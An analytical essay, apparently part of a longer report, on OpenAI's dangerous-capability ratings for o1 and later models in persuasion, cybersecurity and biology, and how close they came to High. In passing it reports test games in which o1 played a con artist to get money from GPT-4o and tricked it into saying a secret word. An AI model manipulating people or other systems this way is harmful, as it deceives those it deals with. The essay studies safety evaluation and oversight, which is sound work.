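Persuasion is the only category in which OpenAI published both a score for o1 and a higher mark to compare it with. Under OpenAI's framework, a Medium model is about as persuasive as typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

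OpenAI was partly concerned about cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, but a model can produce material up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing. Running a campaign with a model rated Medium is therefore like having a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

GPT-4o reached Medium only narrowly. Its text was more persuasive than professional writers' text in three of 12 comparisons, and its voice was less persuasive than people were. Press reports raised doubts about that rating. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after the launch had found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's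 internal standard for persuasion.

The significance of this finding depends on which standard the analysis used. If it was the line between Low and Medium, the finding is consistent with the August scorecard, and OpenAI's rules still allowed the release. If it was the line for High, the scorecard was wrong and the release broke those rules. The first seems more likely, because OpenAI described GPT-4o's text as only marginally Medium. In either case, the finding came after the launch, which suggests that OpenAI had allowed too little time for the first tests.

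### What the 95th-percentile mark shows about o1

In OpenAI's test with arguments from Reddit, a reply from o1 had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of getting a higher grade from human evaluators than a random human reply. OpenAI counted anything above 95 per cent as clearly superhuman performance. If that was also the threshold for High, o1 was 5 to 15 percentage points below it.

Percentage points are a misleading measure near the top of such a scale. Suppose that grades for both kinds of reply follow bell curves of equal width, with averages *δ* standard deviations apart. The chance that the model's reply wins is then Φ(*δ*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A chance of 80 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, 90 per cent to 1.8 and 95 per cent to 2.3. To reach 95 per cent, o1 therefore needed to improve by about 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending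 on where it stood in OpenAI's range of 80 to 90 per cent.

A user could close much of that distance by asking for several replies and sending the best. On the same assumptions, a model that wins 80 per cent of the time with one reply would win about 98 per cent with the best of five. This exaggerates the gain, because some of the spread in grades comes from disagreement among evaluators, and the user may not recognise the best reply. Human campaigners can also choose among drafts, but OpenAI's figure is for a single attempt, and a cheap model makes it easy to generate many.

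Other tests put the models in a different order. When people compared short political messages, the version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 per cent of the time against the latest GPT-4o. The released o1 did not take part because it refused to write such messages. OpenAI noted that this GPT-4o reflected more data on what users liked. The GPT-4o in use in December was not quite the one that OpenAI had rated in August, and it may have become more persuasive since then.

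OpenAI also used two games to test how well its models could manipulate GPT-4o. In the first, a model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had just received an imaginary $100. The released o1 obtained a payment in 27 per cent of 1,000 conversations, 3 percentage points more than the version without safety training, although it extracted slightly less money in total. In the second, a model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, and the o1 models did roughly 20 per cent better than GPT-4o. These results suggest that o1 was somewhat better at manipulation than at writing political messages, but manipulating a model is a poor test of the ability to manipulate people.

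The distance to High is uncertain. OpenAI said it rated o1 Medium because the model did not outperform top human writers. But a nationwide movement depends on trust, repetition and reach as well as good arguments. OpenAI's 2023 mock scorecard sketched a test in which people talk to a digital "friend" over a long period, but OpenAI reported no such test of o1. The number it did publish therefore measures only a small part of what the High definition describes.

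### How OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI itself soon came to doubt these tests. In February 2025 it rated deep research, its tool for long web searches, Medium for persuasion. It reasoned in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that the tool wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. It also said it was reconsidering its approach because the influence operations it had found on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional attachment.

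Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain which condition persuasion failed to meet. Slow changes in public opinion fit the last condition poorly, and the problems with the tests suggest that persuasion was also hard to measure. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

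The revision also abolished the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI now decides only whether a model has reached High or Critical, and it may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is simpler, but outsiders lost a warning sign, since a move from Low to Medium had at least shown that a model was getting closer to High. Under the new rules GPT-4o would not have been rated Medium, because it had reached that level only in persuasion.

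### What o3's results imply about the hacking threshold

For cybersecurity, later results help to estimate the missing *T*. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, solved 59 per cent of the professional hacking challenges, and OpenAI still judged this insufficient for High. The near-final o1 had solved 13 per cent. If the tests are comparable, o1 was at least 46 points below the threshold. Even if better elicitation had tripled its score, it would have reached only 39 per cent.

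The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its selection of challenges and rewrote the definition of High between the two models. It also never published a cut-off in advance. If OpenAI raised its standard as scores rose, o3's rating is weak evidence of what the company would have counted as High in 2024.

OpenAI got better evidence from a new test in which it told both models to break into two small simulated networks. One imitated an online shop, where the attacker had to find a password on a poorly protected server and use it to reach sensitive data. The other was easier and had two machines. The models tried each task first with only the goal, then with a rough plan, and finally with part of the code needed to solve it.

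| Help given | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Failed both | Failed both |
| Rough plan | Failed both | Failed both |
| Part of the solution code | Solved the easier one | Solved both |

One way to reach High under the 2023 framework was to carry out an attack on well-defended systems after receiving a detailed strategy. o1 could not do this even on easier targets, with up to 12 attempts at each. Some of these failures may not reflect its actual ability, as OpenAI observed that the older models did not always read the code it gave them. Still, o1 clearly failed what is close to a proper test for ruling out High capability.

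OpenAI also reasoned well about the margin for deep research. That tool could look up published solutions to hacking challenges, which inflated its score. OpenAI counted even those attempts as successes and still found the tool below High. Because the error raised the score, it strengthened the case for a rating below High. A similar calculation for o1, with generous assumptions about missed ability, would have answered much of the criticism.

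### How soon later models reached High

The time OpenAI took to reach the High threshold is another measure of how far below it the models stood. The later ratings appear below, with the time from o1's release to each.

| Model | Date | After o1 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | – | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Under 3 months | Medium, "on the cusp" of High | Medium |
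| o3 | April 2025 | 4 months | Below High, "on the cusp" | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 7 months | High, as a precaution | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 14 months | – | High, as a precaution |

OpenAI first forecast a High rating in one of these system cards in February 2025. It wrote that several biology tests indicated "our models are on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It was spending more on safeguards in preparation.

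In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach High (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). He was concerned that they would help people copy threats that experts already understood, but he did not yet expect them to create entirely new ones. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

OpenAI wasn't alone in expecting this. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models.

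### The case that the margin was thin

A critic can argue from these dates that o1 was close to High in biology. OpenAI rated it Medium in December, and within 12 weeks it thought its models were close to High. "Our models" might include o1, although OpenAI did not name it. The test results offered little reassurance in either month. OpenAI disclosed in April that people had averaged 40 per cent on the virology questions, on which o1 had scored 59 per cent.

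A critic can add that OpenAI had changed its standard of proof. By July 2025, OpenAI would rate a model High if it could not rule out that level of risk. Nine months earlier, Righetti had found that o1-preview's tests did not rule it out either. If OpenAI had applied its 2025 standard in 2024, it might have rated o1-preview High as well.

METR's measurements of o3 were higher than it had projected from earlier trends. A company that sets *g* by the past trend will therefore sometimes set it too low, which is another reason against a narrow margin.

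But the months between o1 and ChatGPT agent are a poor measure of *e*, the ability already present in o1 that nobody had brought out. They reflect how fast OpenAI built better models, and a better model does not make an old one more dangerous. Someone who stole o1 in December 2024 would not have had o3 by April. The speed of progress does affect how soon a company must test again and how early it must prepare its safeguards.

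The precautionary ratings may also understate how far the models stood below High. OpenAI stopped being confident that a model was below High in July 2025, which could be well before any model reached it. In the Active Site trial, novices using models as strong as o3 got only modest help with laboratory work. That is consistent with a wide gap between o1 and the real danger, although o1's written tests could not show one.

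### The case that the ratings gave correct warning

OpenAI can read the same sequence as a success, because it had introduced several levels to see threats coming, and no model went straight from Low to High. In biology, the rating rose from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that High was near, and applied it in July. In cybersecurity, the rating rose from Low to Medium a year before the first High rating.

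The Medium rating for o1-preview was the most useful part of this record because it came ten months before ChatGPT agent's rating. In that time, a company can, for example, train filters for dangerous requests and tighten its security.

The ratings were a weaker warning to people outside OpenAI. Medium imposed no new duty on OpenAI and could mean anything from just above Low to just below High. Readers could not tell from the o1 card whether High was three months or three years away, and could tell only when the deep research card came out 12 weeks later. OpenAI's view may have changed a great deal over those weeks, or it may have had similar expectations in December and left them out. Outsiders cannot tell which, but a one-sentence forecast in the o1 card would have made its Medium rating much more informative.
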